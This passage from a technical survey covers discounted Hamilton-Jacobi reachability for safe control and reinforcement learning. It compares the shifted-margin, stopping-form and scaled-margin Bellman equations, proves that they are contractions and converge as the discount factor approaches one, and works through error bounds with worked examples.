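However, the answer covers only K steps. In the corridor where the disturbance pushes harder, the cart fails by step 10 from every starting position. With a horizon of five steps, the value at the centre is 0.4, and every position within 0.5 of the centre counts as safe, so all of these positions are false-safe states. A longer horizon reduces this error, but training then has to propagate information back through more steps. The finite horizon also makes time an extra input to the learned value.

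Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network V_θ(x, t) directly on the continuous-time equation. At randomly sampled states and times, they measure the residual, which is the amount by which the network violates the equation:

| min{ g(x) − V_θ, ∂V_θ/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V_θ·F(x, u, d) } |.

Bansal and Tomlin add a penalty for any difference between V_θ(x, T) and g(x), because without it the network could settle on a constant. They start training at the final time and slowly extend it to earlier times, so that the known values can spread backwards. The method doesn't need a grid, and they applied it to a nine-dimensional collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem in a narrow passage.

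Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics F. It also needs accurate gradients of the value, which the common ReLU networks represent poorly because they consist of flat pieces. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions inside the network instead. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) adds that DeepReach uses data inefficiently when the dynamics and constraints are complex.

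Several successors address these weaknesses. One writes the network as V_θ(x, t) = g(x) + (T − t)Π_θ(x, t), where Π_θ is the learned part, so the value at the final time T is exactly g(x) for any weights. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists others that guide training with quickly computed solutions of linear equations or with model predictive control, which plans repeatedly over a short horizon. The model predictive control approach first handled a single player and now has a version with an adversary.

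El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) object in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that a residual enforces only local consistency and does not by itself characterise the whole solution. With exact final values, the finite-horizon equation has a single viscosity solution, so the objection matters mainly for imperfect networks, which can have a small average residual at sampled points and a large error elsewhere. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) adapts existing convergence analysis for neural equation solvers to DeepReach, but convergence in the limit does not guarantee that a particular trained network is accurate.

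In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) return to discrete steps and drop the gradients. They split the horizon into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. They find good moves by setting each input to its upper and lower limits and comparing the values of the resulting next states. Before freezing a window, they correct its values against simulated trajectories, because any remaining error would carry into the boundary condition for the window before it. They give extra weight to states that are safe according to the network but unsafe in simulation.

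They tested the method on a 13-dimensional drone that had to fly through a gate. Among the starting states from which each method's own policy failed, the value function had labelled these shares safe:

| Method | Failed starts labelled safe |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0.14% |
| DeepReach with model predictive control | 1.95% |
| ISAACS, trained with a discount | 67.67% |

In a 40-dimensional network problem with a known solution, the mean squared errors were 0.006, 0.007 and 1.717, in the same order. The improvement cannot be attributed to removing the discount alone, because the methods also train their policies differently and Feng and colleagues tuned the rival methods themselves.

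Restricting moves to their limits can lower the value. In the safe corridor, the best move at the centre is to hold still, which gives a value of 0.9. A controller that must push by exactly 0.2 one way or the other can end up 0.3 from the centre, so its value is 0.7. The loss shrinks as the time step gets smaller, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not converge to the exact optimum in discrete time. The method also assumes that the inputs enter the dynamics linearly. It samples the entire state space, which they expect to scale poorly to tasks with many dimensions and physical contact.

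### Only safe or unsafe

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the infinite horizon and give up the margin. Let s(x) be 0 in the failure set and 1 outside it, and let c(x, u) be 1 if the controller can still avoid failure for ever after taking action u. Then

c(x, u) = s(x) · max over u' of c(f(x, u), u').

An action is safe if the current state is not a failure and some action is safe in the next state. Updating with this rule is not a contraction either. Any two different functions with values 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart, so a contraction would have to make every pair equal in a single update, which this rule does not do.

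The wrong solutions are easier to describe when only two values are available. One of them labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, a controller that starts in the region labelled safe and takes only actions labelled safe stays there forever and never fails. They also prove that no state outside that region can reach it. The region may still leave out some safe states. For example, if a robot could operate safely in either of two rooms with no door between them, a solution can label one room safe and the other unsafe.

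To avoid the all-unsafe solution, the algorithm uses some state-action pairs already known to be safe, such as those close to a pendulum's upright balance. It trains a network to classify actions as safe or unsafe, using these pairs and the unsafe pairs that the equation identifies in collected data. After each round of training, it recomputes the unsafe labels and trains again until the network's predictions match all of them. The known safe pairs kept the network from labeling everything unsafe in the experiments, but there is no proof that they always will.

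The test system was a pendulum with two state dimensions and five possible torques, and falling past the horizontal counted as failure. The binary critic had fewer failures during training than the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.9999, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic matched that safety only with a strict threshold, which left the controller fewer actions to choose from. Part of the binary critic's advantage may come from the safe examples it received.

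A binary answer does not measure the distance to failure, so a filter cannot use it to keep a chosen safety margin. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems with a finite set of actions and no adversary.

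## What exactly is discounted, and how do the formulations differ?

Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by γ^t, and the discounted rewards still add up to a sensible score. Discounting safety margins the same way inside a minimum can let the most distant events determine the result, although discounting is meant to make later events count less. Suppose a robot stands still 2 metres from a wall forever, and γ = 0.9. Its discounted margins are 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, approaching a lower limit of zero as time goes to infinity.

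Akametalu and colleagues trace the problem to the sign of the margin. Multiplying a margin by γ^t moves it towards zero. This raises a negative margin, so the later it occurs, the less likely it is to be the minimum, as intended. But it lowers a positive margin, so the later it occurs, the more likely it is to be the minimum. There are three ways to deal with this, and they give different values for the same trajectory.

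### The shifted margin

Akametalu and colleagues discount a quantity that is never positive. Let L be an upper bound on the margin, so that g − L is at most zero everywhere. The payoff is

J = L + min over t of γ^t (g(x_t) − L).

Without discounting, the two L's cancel and J is again the smallest margin. For the robot at 2 metres, with L = 5, the candidates are 5 − 3 = 2 now, 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 one step later, and larger numbers after that, so the minimum is 2, which is correct.

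The one-step equation is simplest for U = V_γ − L and h = g − L:

U(x) = min{ h(x), γ max_u min_d U(f(x, u, d)) }.

Adding L back gives the equation for V_γ itself:

V_γ(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − γ)L + γ max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) }.

The second term in the undiscounted Isaacs equation is the future value alone. The discounted equation replaces it at every step with a weighted average of the future value and L, the best possible margin, with a small weight on L.

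In continuous time, with discount rate λ, the equation becomes

0 = min{ g(x) − V_γ(x), max_u min_d ∇V_γ(x)·F(x, u, d) + λ(L − V_γ(x)) }.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that the discounted equation has exactly one viscosity solution. The low constants that solved the undiscounted equation do not solve this one. A constant c below every margin has zero gradient, so the second entry is λ(L − c), which is positive. The first entry is also positive, so the minimum of the two cannot be zero.

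The payoff depends on L. Suppose a trajectory has margins 1, 0, −1, −1, and so on, so it fails at step 2. With γ = 0.9 and L = 1, its payoff is 1 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.62. With L = 10, the same failure contributes 10 + 0.81 × (−11) = 1.09. This is larger than the margin of 1 at the start, so the payoff is +1, which is positive even though the trajectory fails. Akametalu and colleagues clip the margin to lie between −L and L, and say that L is usually the largest magnitude on the domain. A designer can choose a smaller L, because capping large positive margins does not change the failure set.

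### The stopping form

Fisac and colleagues introduced a different equation for a single player, and Hsu and colleagues added the disturbance:

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) }.

This formulation needs no bound L. It was designed for reinforcement learning, where the margin's maximum size may be unknown in advance. At γ = 0 the value is the current margin, and as γ approaches 1 the equation becomes the undiscounted one. Hsu and colleagues write it with an average over the players' actions because their learned policies are random.

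The payoff behind this equation is less obvious. Moving the first term inside the minimum gives

V_γ(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − γ) g(x) + γ max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) },

which is the shifted-margin equation with the current margin g(x) in place of L. Substituting the equation into itself along a fixed trajectory with margins g₀, g₁, g₂, ... then gives

J = min over k of [ (1 − γ)(g₀ + γg₁ + ... + γ^(k−1) g_(k−1)) + γ^k g_k ].

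The weights in the bracket add up to one. The margin at step k has weight γ^k, and the earlier margins share the remaining 1 − γ^k. A failure therefore counts for less if the earlier margins were large.

### The scaled margin

It is also possible to keep the plain product after all:

J = min over t of γ^t g(x_t), V_γ(x) = min{ g(x), γ max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) },

with an infimum where the minimum is not attained. Its attraction is that γ^t is positive, so multiplying by it never changes a sign. The payoff is negative exactly when the trajectory fails, whatever γ is.

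All three equations have the form

V_γ(x) = min{ g(x), (1 − γ)B + γ max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) },

and differ only in B, the number that fills the gap left by the discount. On the trajectory with margins 1, 0, −1, −1, ..., the failure at step 2 has weight 0.81, so the remaining 0.19 decides the difference:

| Design | B | Contribution of the 0.19 | Payoff for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted margin, L = 1 | L | 0.19 × 1 = 0.19 | −0.62 |
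| Stopping form | g(x) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.1 | −0.71 |
| Scaled margin | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| No discount | none | none | −1 |

In continuous time, the second entry of the variational inequality gains the term λ(B − V_γ), which pulls the value towards B. Depending on the formulation, B is L, the current margin or zero.

### Why every version is a contraction

The three designs share one form, so one proof covers them all, including the two-player case. Let W₁ and W₂ be any two bounded guesses for the value function, and let δ be the largest difference between them at any state.

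The first step is a lemma about max-min. At every possible next state, W₁ is at most W₂ + δ. For a given control, the disturbance's minimum over W₁ is therefore at most its minimum over W₂, plus δ. This holds for every control, so it also holds for the best one:

max_u min_d W₁(f(x, u, d)) ≤ max_u min_d W₂(f(x, u, d)) + δ.

The same argument works with W₁ and W₂ exchanged, so the two max-min values differ by at most δ. This bound holds even if the players choose different moves under the two guesses.

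The update then multiplies the max-min value by γ, which reduces the difference to at most γδ. Adding (1 − γ)B to both values leaves the difference unchanged, and taking the minimum of each with g(x) cannot increase it. After one update, the guesses therefore differ by at most γδ at every state.

Akametalu and colleagues prove this for the shifted margin on a grid, where the next state usually falls between grid points and the program interpolates. Their interpolation is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so it cannot enlarge the difference either. The lemma also holds with the order of play reversed.

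When γ < 1, the contraction mapping theorem gives a single bounded solution, and after k updates the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. With γ = 1, the same proof shows only that the error does not grow, so the undiscounted update can stay at a wrong solution.

Without discounting, an estimate of −0.3 for the robot switched off 2 metres from the wall never changed. In the stopping form with γ = 0.9, the estimate rises to −0.07 after one update, 0.137 after two and above 1.9 after 30, and it converges to the correct value of 2. With the shifted margin, it also converges to 2 for any L of at least 2. The scaled margin also gives a single solution, but it is zero instead of 2.

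### Reusing an old solution

Akametalu and colleagues measured how much time an old solution saves as the first guess for a similar system. They solved the shifted-margin equation for a point with controlled acceleration and for a pursuit game between two vehicles, then changed the players' abilities and solved it again from both starts. These are the times on their finest grids, with 160 points per axis for the two-dimensional problem and 80 for the three-dimensional one:

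| Change to the system | Standard start | Start from old solution |
|---|---|---|
| Point accelerates twice as hard | 2.73 s | 2.30 s |
| Point accelerates half as hard | 1.26 s | 1.12 s |
| Evader turns 50% faster | 417 s | 309 s |
| Pursuer turns 50% faster | 301 s | 297 s |

The savings are useful but modest, ranging from 1% to 26%. They are largest when the change helps the controller. These cases also need the discount, because the old values are too low. When the controller gets weaker or its opponent stronger, the old values are too high, and the undiscounted update would still lower them to the correct values.

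A contraction also allows a multigrid method, which solves the problem on a coarse grid first and uses the result as the starting guess on a fine one. For the accelerating point, this cut the total time, including the coarse solve, from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. For the pursuit game on the finest grid, it only cut the time from 352 to 351 seconds.

For a single player, Akametalu and colleagues also prove that policy iteration converges. This method computes the value of one fixed policy, improves the policy, and repeats. With 500 possible actions, it took 326 seconds, five times as long as value iteration. Building the transition tables took all but 10 of those seconds, so better code might make policy iteration the faster method.

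All these runs stopped once an update changed no value by more than 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the contraction then guarantees only that the error is below about 0.1.

### Is 1 − γ the chance that the episode ends?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step, because the expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the discounted sum. Papers on safety games often apply this reading to the stopping form. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call γ the probability that the episode continues. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the discounting of Fisac and colleagues as probabilistic. But Hsu and colleagues speak only of a time discount.

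The obvious reading of V_γ is the expected smallest margin up to a random final step, where the episode ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. For the margins 1, 0, −1, −1, ... and γ = 0.9, the smallest margin is 1 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.09 and −1 with probability 0.81. The expectation is −0.71, which is exactly the value the stopping form gives.

Now let the margins be 0, 1, −1, −1, and so on. The smallest margin so far is 0 at the first two steps and −1 from then on, so its expectation is −0.81. The equation, worked backwards from the failure, gives:

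- at step 2, −1
- at step 1, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} = −0.8
- at step 0, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × min{0, −0.8} = −0.72

The results differ because the margin rises to 1 at step 1. An episode that ends there has a smallest margin of 0, from step 0. But the equation computes the value at step 1 without using the earlier margins, so it counts that ending as 1. At step 0, it then takes the smaller of the current margin and the average over all possible endings. It should take the smaller of the current margin and each ending's value, then average the results.

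The minimum of a number and an average is never smaller than the average of the separate minima. The stopping form is therefore at least as high as the expected smallest margin, and the two agree when the margin never increases. The gap can change the safety verdict. For margins 0.1, 10, −1, −1, ..., the expected smallest margin is −0.79, while the stopping form gives +0.1. To compute the expected smallest margin properly, a program would have to include the smallest margin so far in the state, which adds one dimension.

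The equation exactly describes a game in which the episode still ends by chance with probability 1 − γ at each step, but the disturbance can also end it at any time. The score is the margin when the episode ends, and the disturbance wants it to be low. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the margins are 0, 1, −1, −1, .... Stopping at once would score 0. Waiting for the failure scores 0 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.09 and −1 with probability 0.81, which averages −0.72. Waiting is therefore better for the disturbance, even though the episode might end at the margin of 1 and the disturbance cannot go back to the earlier 0. This is an optimal stopping problem, and Rao and colleagues derive the payoff of their own equation from the theory of such problems.

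### The price of an exact sign

In theory, the scaled margin classifies every state correctly at any discount factor. But if the machine never fails and its margins are bounded, γ^t g(x_t) shrinks to zero and the payoff is exactly zero, so every safe state has the value zero.

This is the same flat function that undiscounted value iteration produced when it started from zero, and a safety filter with a positive threshold can't use it. All actions that keep the machine safe also have the same, optimal value, whether they lead to the middle of the safe set or to its edge.

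Unsafe states have negative values, but these can be tiny. If the robot is going to overshoot the wall by one metre in 100 steps, its value at γ = 0.9 is −0.000027. A neural network that is accurate to 0.01 cannot distinguish such a state from a safe one. At that accuracy, it misses a one-metre failure that is 44 or more steps away at γ = 0.9, or 459 or more at γ = 0.99. Approximation error therefore gives the learned solution a finite horizon, even though the exact equation has none.

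Discounting also affects how steep the value can be. Trajectories from two nearby starting states may separate exponentially, and the effect on the payoff stays proportional to their initial distance only if the discount shrinks it at least as fast. El-Hajj and colleagues show that, for the scaled margin, a discount rate λ at least as large as the growth rate of the dynamics makes the value Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope has a fixed bound. For the point with controlled acceleration, the standard bound on the growth rate is 1 per second, so λ would have to be at least 1 per second. At that rate, the weight of an event halves every 0.7 seconds. With a weaker discount, the value is still continuous, but its slope may be unbounded.

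A bounded slope makes a learned value easier to check, because a test at one state also gives information about nearby states. According to Solanki and colleagues, later work by Li and others on discrete-time reach-avoid problems uses a value function that is both Lipschitz continuous and the fixed point of a contraction, and certifies the result after learning.

Reach-avoid problems suit the scaled margin better than pure safety does. Let r(x) be a second number for each state, positive exactly inside the target. The machine should make r positive at some time t without having failed up to then, so the payoff is

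J = max over t of min{ γ^t r(x_t), min over s ≤ t of γ^s g(x_s) },

and the equation for the two-player game is

V_γ(x) = min{ g(x), max{ r(x), γ max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d)) } }.

Taking the maximum with r(x) cannot enlarge a difference between two guesses, so the proof above applies and the update is a contraction. The value is positive where the controller can force success with some margin, and zero or negative elsewhere. The states from which the controller wins now have informative values, which rise as the target gets closer, whereas in the safety game the values of those states carried no information. A distant target still contributes less to the value, and at γ = 0.9 every ten additional steps multiply its contribution by about 0.35.

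### Exact sets and contraction together

Three papers from 2026 try to remove the conflict between a contraction and a correct safe set. El-Hajj and colleagues argue that earlier work achieved one or the other, but not both in a single Bellman equation. Their reach-cost value is

W(x) = min over u(·) and t of e^(−λt) g(x_t),

where g is negative inside a target that the controller wants to enter. This is the scaled margin in continuous time. In the terms of the safety game, their controller plays the disturbance's part and has no opponent.

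They prove that the value W is the only solution of a contractive Bellman equation, and that the target can be reached from exactly those states where W < 0. An earlier passage in their paper mistakenly uses W ≤ 0, which over an infinite horizon would include every state, since W is never positive. Their differential equation is also printed with an outer minimum, which would force W to be at least g everywhere, whereas W is at most g by definition. The outer minimum should be a maximum.

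El-Hajj and colleagues also separate the Bellman time step from the simulation time step, which programs often treat as one. A longer Bellman step shrinks the error more per update. At λ = 0.1, a one-second step multiplies the error by 0.905, while a step of a tenth of a second multiplies it by 0.99. The simulation still checks the margin at much finer intervals within each Bellman step, so it does not miss a brief visit to the target. The drawback is that their numerical version holds the control constant for the whole Bellman step.

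Solanki and colleagues replace the minimum with a discounted sum, or an integral in continuous time. Their travel-cost value adds up a cost that is zero outside the target and negative inside it. This is the discounted version of a reward of −1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. For the margins 1, 0, −1, −1, ... such a reward gives −0.81 − 0.729 − ... = −8.1. Standard reinforcement learning equations apply to this value unchanged, and the sign is again exact.

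Unlike the minimum, the sum grows with the time spent inside the set as well as with the depth, so a long shallow violation can score the same as a short deep one. The sum is also zero at every state from which the set cannot be reached, so it has the same flat region as the scaled margin.

Neither paper includes a disturbance. Both treat only the problem of reaching a set, and state that the problem of avoiding one is analogous, with the controller maximising. This is easy to accept for the discrete equations, and the max-min lemma even adds the second player without further work. In continuous time, the analogy needs a further condition. Suppose that only the line y = 0 is safe, with g = −|y|, and that the controller must change y at a rate of exactly +1 or −1. By switching quickly it can stay as close to the line as it likes, so the best payoff it can approach is zero, the value of a safe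 state, even though every trajectory leaves the line. The undiscounted value has the same defect. Requiring the set of possible velocities to be convex would remove it.

Rao and colleagues do include an adversary, and they combine safety with a task. Write r for the task reward, which is never negative, S for the safety value of the current policies, and x' for the next state. For deterministic dynamics, their equation is

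Q(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(x) } + γ min{ r + max_u' min_d' Q(x', u', d'), S(x, u, d) }.

The safety value S caps the task value. An action that leads to failure has a negative S, so its joint value is low however high its expected return.

The cap can also bind on safe actions, where it should not. If a safe action has a return of 50 and a safety value of 3, the cap removes most of the return. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the safety margin by a large constant K. Their theorem on optimal task performance requires K to be at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest reward and δ is the lowest unscaled safety value of any safe policy on the safe set. At γ = 0.99 this is 101 × R/δ. They acknowledge that such a large factor can make training numerically unstable, and that K needs tuning in practice.

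Rao and colleagues read the safe set from the sign of S, the stopping form, only in the limit as γ approaches one, so their paper does not give an exact safe set at a fixed discount. The update for S is a contraction only while the policies stay fixed, and the update for Q is a contraction only while S stays fixed. But the policies come from Q, so a tiny change in Q can switch the best action and change S abruptly. They handle this by learning S much faster than Q. They prove convergence for finite tables of states and actions under further assumptions, including a starting point close to a safe configuration.

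## How does the undiscounted problem return as the discount factor approaches one?

At any fixed discount factor, the stopping form solves a different game from the one the designer cares about, so Rao and colleagues and others who use it appeal to the limit as γ approaches one. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the two-player stopping form to cars that must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. They prove that the update is a contraction, but state the limit in one sentence without proof. The proof of the limit is short, and it also shows that the error is always in the same direction, which is the dangerous one for a safety game.

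### Proving the limit

The smaller of two numbers g and m equals g − max{0, g − m}. With this identity the stopping form becomes

V_γ(x) = g(x) − γ max{0, g(x) − max_u min_d V_γ(f(x, u, d))}.

The term max{0, ...} is the remaining loss, or how far best play will push the value below the present margin. The undiscounted equation subtracts all of this loss, while the discounted one subtracts only a fraction γ of it.

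We treat the right-hand side as an update that turns one guess into the next. A higher guess never gives a lower result, and a larger γ never gives a higher one. We also need a bounded margin, which clipping ensures, and we need the two moves to determine the next state without randomness.

The first step is to show that V_γ ≥ V. Applying the discounted update to V gives a result that is at least V at every state, because the update would return V with γ = 1 and subtracts less with γ < 1. Raising the input to the update never lowers its output, so repeating the update never lowers the result at any state. Because the update is a contraction, these results converge to V_γ, which is therefore at least V.

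V_γ also never rises as γ grows. Applying the update for γ = 0.95 to the solution for γ = 0.9 gives a result that is nowhere higher than that solution, because the update subtracts more than the one for 0.9 does. Further updates never raise the result, and they converge to the solution for 0.95.

At each state, then, the discounted values fall as γ approaches one and cannot drop below V, so they approach some limit W(x) ≥ V(x). Suppose both players have finitely many moves. Each state then has finitely many possible successors, the values of all of them converge, and so does their max-min. Letting γ go to one on both sides of the equation gives

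W(x) = g(x) − max{0, g(x) − max_u min_d W(f(x, u, d))},

which is the undiscounted Isaacs equation. V is the greatest solution of that equation, so W ≤ V. Together with W ≥ V this gives W = V.

Without the first two steps, the limit could be any of the wrong solutions, such as a constant below every margin. The discounted values do not converge to those solutions because they approach V from above.

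The same argument works for the shifted margin. The scaled margin keeps the sign exact at every γ, but it is zero on the whole safe set for every γ < 1. Its limit is therefore min{V, 0}, one of the capped solutions, rather than V.

### When the moves are not finite

When the controller has infinitely many moves, exchanging the limit with its maximum can fail. Suppose the controller begins by choosing any whole number n. The machine then runs with a margin of 1 for n steps and fails with a margin of −1. Every choice ends in failure, so V = −1 at the start. The discounted value after choosing n is 1 − 2γ^n, which the controller can bring as close to 1 as it wants by choosing a large n. The starting state therefore has V_γ = 1 for every γ < 1, and the limit as γ approaches 1 is 1 instead of −1.

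A compact set of controls rules this out if the margin and the dynamics are continuous. In ordinary control problems, compact means closed and bounded, as the robot's range of accelerations from −3 to 3 is. The controller has a best move for each γ. As γ approaches one, these moves cluster around at least one move in the set, and continuity makes that move as good in the limit as the moves near it. The disturbance needs no such condition because the discounted values fall as γ rises, and for falling values, taking the minimum before or after the limit gives the same result.

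Compactness is still required when the formulation has an exact sign. In the example, the scaled margin gives −γ^n for each n, so the controller can get arbitrarily close to 0, the value of a safe state, but not reach it. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) assume compact sets for both players in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the reach-avoid game has the correct winning set for every γ.

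### The direction of the error

Since V_γ ≥ V, every truly safe state has V_γ ≥ 0, so the discounted safe set contains the true one. Any extra states are false-safe states. Raising γ removes them but never removes a safe state. If there are finitely many states and moves, some γ below one gives exactly the true safe set, because each unsafe state has a discount factor beyond which its value stays negative, and any γ between the largest of these and one works.

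Akametalu and colleagues prove the same inequality for the shifted margin. In their pursuit game, the pursuer can force capture from every state where the discounted value predicts it.

For reach-avoid problems the error has the opposite direction. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, state this contrast with pure avoidance themselves. Let r(x) again be positive exactly inside the target. Their equation for a single player, with the signs converted, is

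V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) min{ r(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ r(x), max_u V_γ(f(x, u)) } }.

The difference lies in the score for an episode that ends now. In pure avoidance this score is g(x), so a robot heading for the wall succeeds if the episode ends before it hits. In the reach-avoid equation the score is min{r(x), g(x)}, which is negative unless the robot has reached the target, so the robot fails if the episode ends before it arrives.

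For any future value m, min{r, g} is at most min{g, max{r, m}}, so mixing in min{r, g} can only lower the result. The earlier argument then applies with its inequalities reversed, so V_γ is at most V and rises with γ. The controller can therefore succeed from every state in a discounted reach-avoid set.

Hsu and colleagues prove that V_γ converges to V by taking the limit along each trajectory and then exchanging the limit with the maximum over controls. They do not justify the exchange, but it is valid because the values rise with γ, and a maximum can always be exchanged with a rising limit. When there is an adversary, the disturbance's set of moves has to be compact.

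They also prove that each reach-avoid set contains those for smaller γ, and that the sets approach the true one in Hausdorff distance. For nested sets, this distance measures how far a point of the larger set can be from the smaller set. The theorem assumes that the true set has an interior and that V is nowhere locally constant on its zero level set. The published proof picks a γ for each point separately, so finding a single γ that works for the whole set also requires the set to be bounded. For example, on an endless road leading to a target, a car can reach the target from every starting point, but with a bounded r, the set for each γ < 1 contains only a finite stretch of the road.

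One example used a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It had to reach a target box without touching three obstacles or the edges of its domain. With a table of 81 by 241 cells, the discounted set barely extended beyond the target at the lowest γ. As γ rose, the set grew towards the true set while staying inside it. A neural network gave similar sets, with some errors near the boundary.

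The guarantee covers only exact solutions. For a simulated car with three state dimensions, the networks had false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9% at two turning rates. A false success is a case where the network predicted success but its own policy then failed. Approximation errors can make predictions too optimistic or too pessimistic, and in these cases they outweighed the built-in caution.

A designer can sometimes use the cautious version for a pure safety problem. If some states are known to be safe forever, such as those where a robot is at rest and its motors can overpower the wind, the designer can make them the target. Any state from which the controller can reach the target without failing is also safe, so discounting never adds unsafe states, though it may leave out safe ones. The method also misses any safe state from which the machine can keep moving safely but cannot stop.

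Feng and colleagues use finite windows, which need no discount, but they offer one as an option for reach-avoid tasks because it rewards reaching the target sooner. In tasks that only require avoiding failure, discounting rewards the controller for failing later.

### How large the error is

Take a machine with a margin of 1 that will certainly fail in k steps, with a margin of −1 from then on. The stopping form weights the failure by γ^k and the earlier margins by 1 − γ^k, so

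V_γ = (1 − γ^k) − γ^k = 1 − 2γ^k.

The true value is −1. The discounted value is positive, so the state looks safe, once γ^k falls below one half:

| γ | A failure looks safe from | With steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps away | 0.7 s |
| 0.99 | 69 steps away | 6.9 s |
| 0.999 | 693 steps away | 69.3 s |

The reach-avoid equation makes the opposite error. If the machine reaches the target in k steps, with no obstacle near, and r is −1 until it arrives and 1 from then on, then V_γ = 2γ^k − 1. This value is negative when γ^k < 1/2, so a certain success counts as a failure at the same distances as before.

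How far ahead a failure remains visible depends on the size of the margins as well as on γ. If the margin is a before a failure k steps away and −b after it, the value is a − (a + b)γ^k, and the state looks safe once γ^k drops below a/(a + b). At γ = 0.99 and b = 1, raising a from 1 to 9 shortens the visible horizon from 69 steps to 11, and lowering a to 0.1 extends it to 239. Clipping large positive margins therefore extends the horizon without changing the failure set, but the value then no longer distinguishes a comfortable clearance from a modest one.

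In most machines the margin shrinks gradually. In the corridor where the disturbance pushes harder than the controller, the margins from the centre under best play are 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and so on, with failure at step 10. If we clip the margin at −1, it reaches this floor at step 19, and the true value is −1 everywhere. For the stopping form and the shifted margin with L = 1, the values at the centre are:

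| γ | Stopping form | Shifted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| 0.95 | −0.28 | +0.25 |
| 0.99 | −0.82 | −0.65 |

At γ = 0.9, the stopping form labels every position within about 0.24 of the centre as safe, although the disturbance can force a crash from any of them in at most ten steps. The value at the centre, which is the highest in the corridor, becomes negative when γ rises above about 0.92, so any larger γ correctly labels the whole corridor as unsafe.

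The shifted margin is more optimistic than the stopping form in every row because it mixes in L instead of the current margin. In general, V ≤ V_γ ≤ Z, where Z is the solution for the shifted margin, so any upper bound on the error of Z also applies to the stopping form.

### A bound and a corrected threshold

Akametalu and colleagues give such a bound. In continuous time, with discount rate λ,

Z(x) − V(x) ≤ (L − V(x)) (1 − exp(−λτ)),

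where τ is the time at which the smallest margin occurs. To derive it, let the disturbance play an attack that forces the margin down to V by time τ. At that time the discounted candidate is at most L + exp(−λτ)(V − L). Z is no larger than this, and subtracting V gives the bound. For a fixed τ and small λ, the error is at most about λτ(L − V), so halving the discount rate roughly halves the bound.

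Akametalu and colleagues define τ along the trajectory on which both players play optimally, but the attack has to succeed by time τ against every controller, including one that delays failure. Suppose the controller can choose between failing at the next step with a margin of −1 and failing after 100 steps with a margin of −1.1, with a margin of 1 until then. Without discounting, the quick failure is better for the controller, so V = −1 and τ is one step under their definition. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the bound would then require Z ≤ −0.98. But with discounting, the slow failure is better, which gives Z = 1 − 0.366 × 2.1 = 0.23. The bound holds if τ is 100 steps, the longest that any controller can delay failure.

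Read with this correction, the bound gives a safer threshold than zero. Suppose the disturbance can force failure within time T from every unsafe state. At the moment of failure the margin is negative, so the discounted candidate is below L − L exp(−λT). Every unsafe state therefore has

Z(x) < L (1 − exp(−λT)),

and a state at or above this threshold is safe. For this purpose T only has to cover the time until failure, which can be shorter than the time until the smallest margin. In steps, the threshold is L(1 − γ^K), where K is the largest number of steps to failure. The corridor at γ = 0.9 has K = 10 and a threshold of 0.65, above the highest value of either formulation, so the filter correctly finds no safe state.

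If some failures take longer than T, the controller can still avoid failure for at least time T from any state that passes the threshold. At λ = 0.1 per second, for example, a value of L/2 guarantees 6.9 seconds without failure.

Akametalu and colleagues plotted the level curves at both thresholds for the double integrator, the accelerating point that must stay within limits on position and speed. They used λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 and assumed that τ was at most 2 seconds, so the corrected thresholds were about 0.18L and 0.33L. The zero level curves enclosed the true safe set, and the corrected curves lay inside it. Both kinds of curve were closer to the true set for the smaller λ, but they didn't report the sizes of the gaps.

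The two seconds are enough here because a point moving at the speed limit of 3 needs 1.5 seconds of full braking to stop. If it cannot stop in time, it hits the wall within 1.5 seconds whatever it does.

The corrected threshold also rejects safe states. If L is the largest distance on the grid, about 2.2, the threshold for λ = 0.1 is about 0.4. A point at rest 0.3 from the wall is safe because it can stay there or move away, but the filter would reject it because its value, 0.3, is below the threshold. The zero threshold accepts unsafe states, and only a smaller discount rate narrows the band between the two thresholds.

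### Why the states do not converge together

The proof shows that V_γ(x) approaches V(x) at each state (pointwise convergence). The convergence need not be uniform, because the largest error over all states may not vanish.

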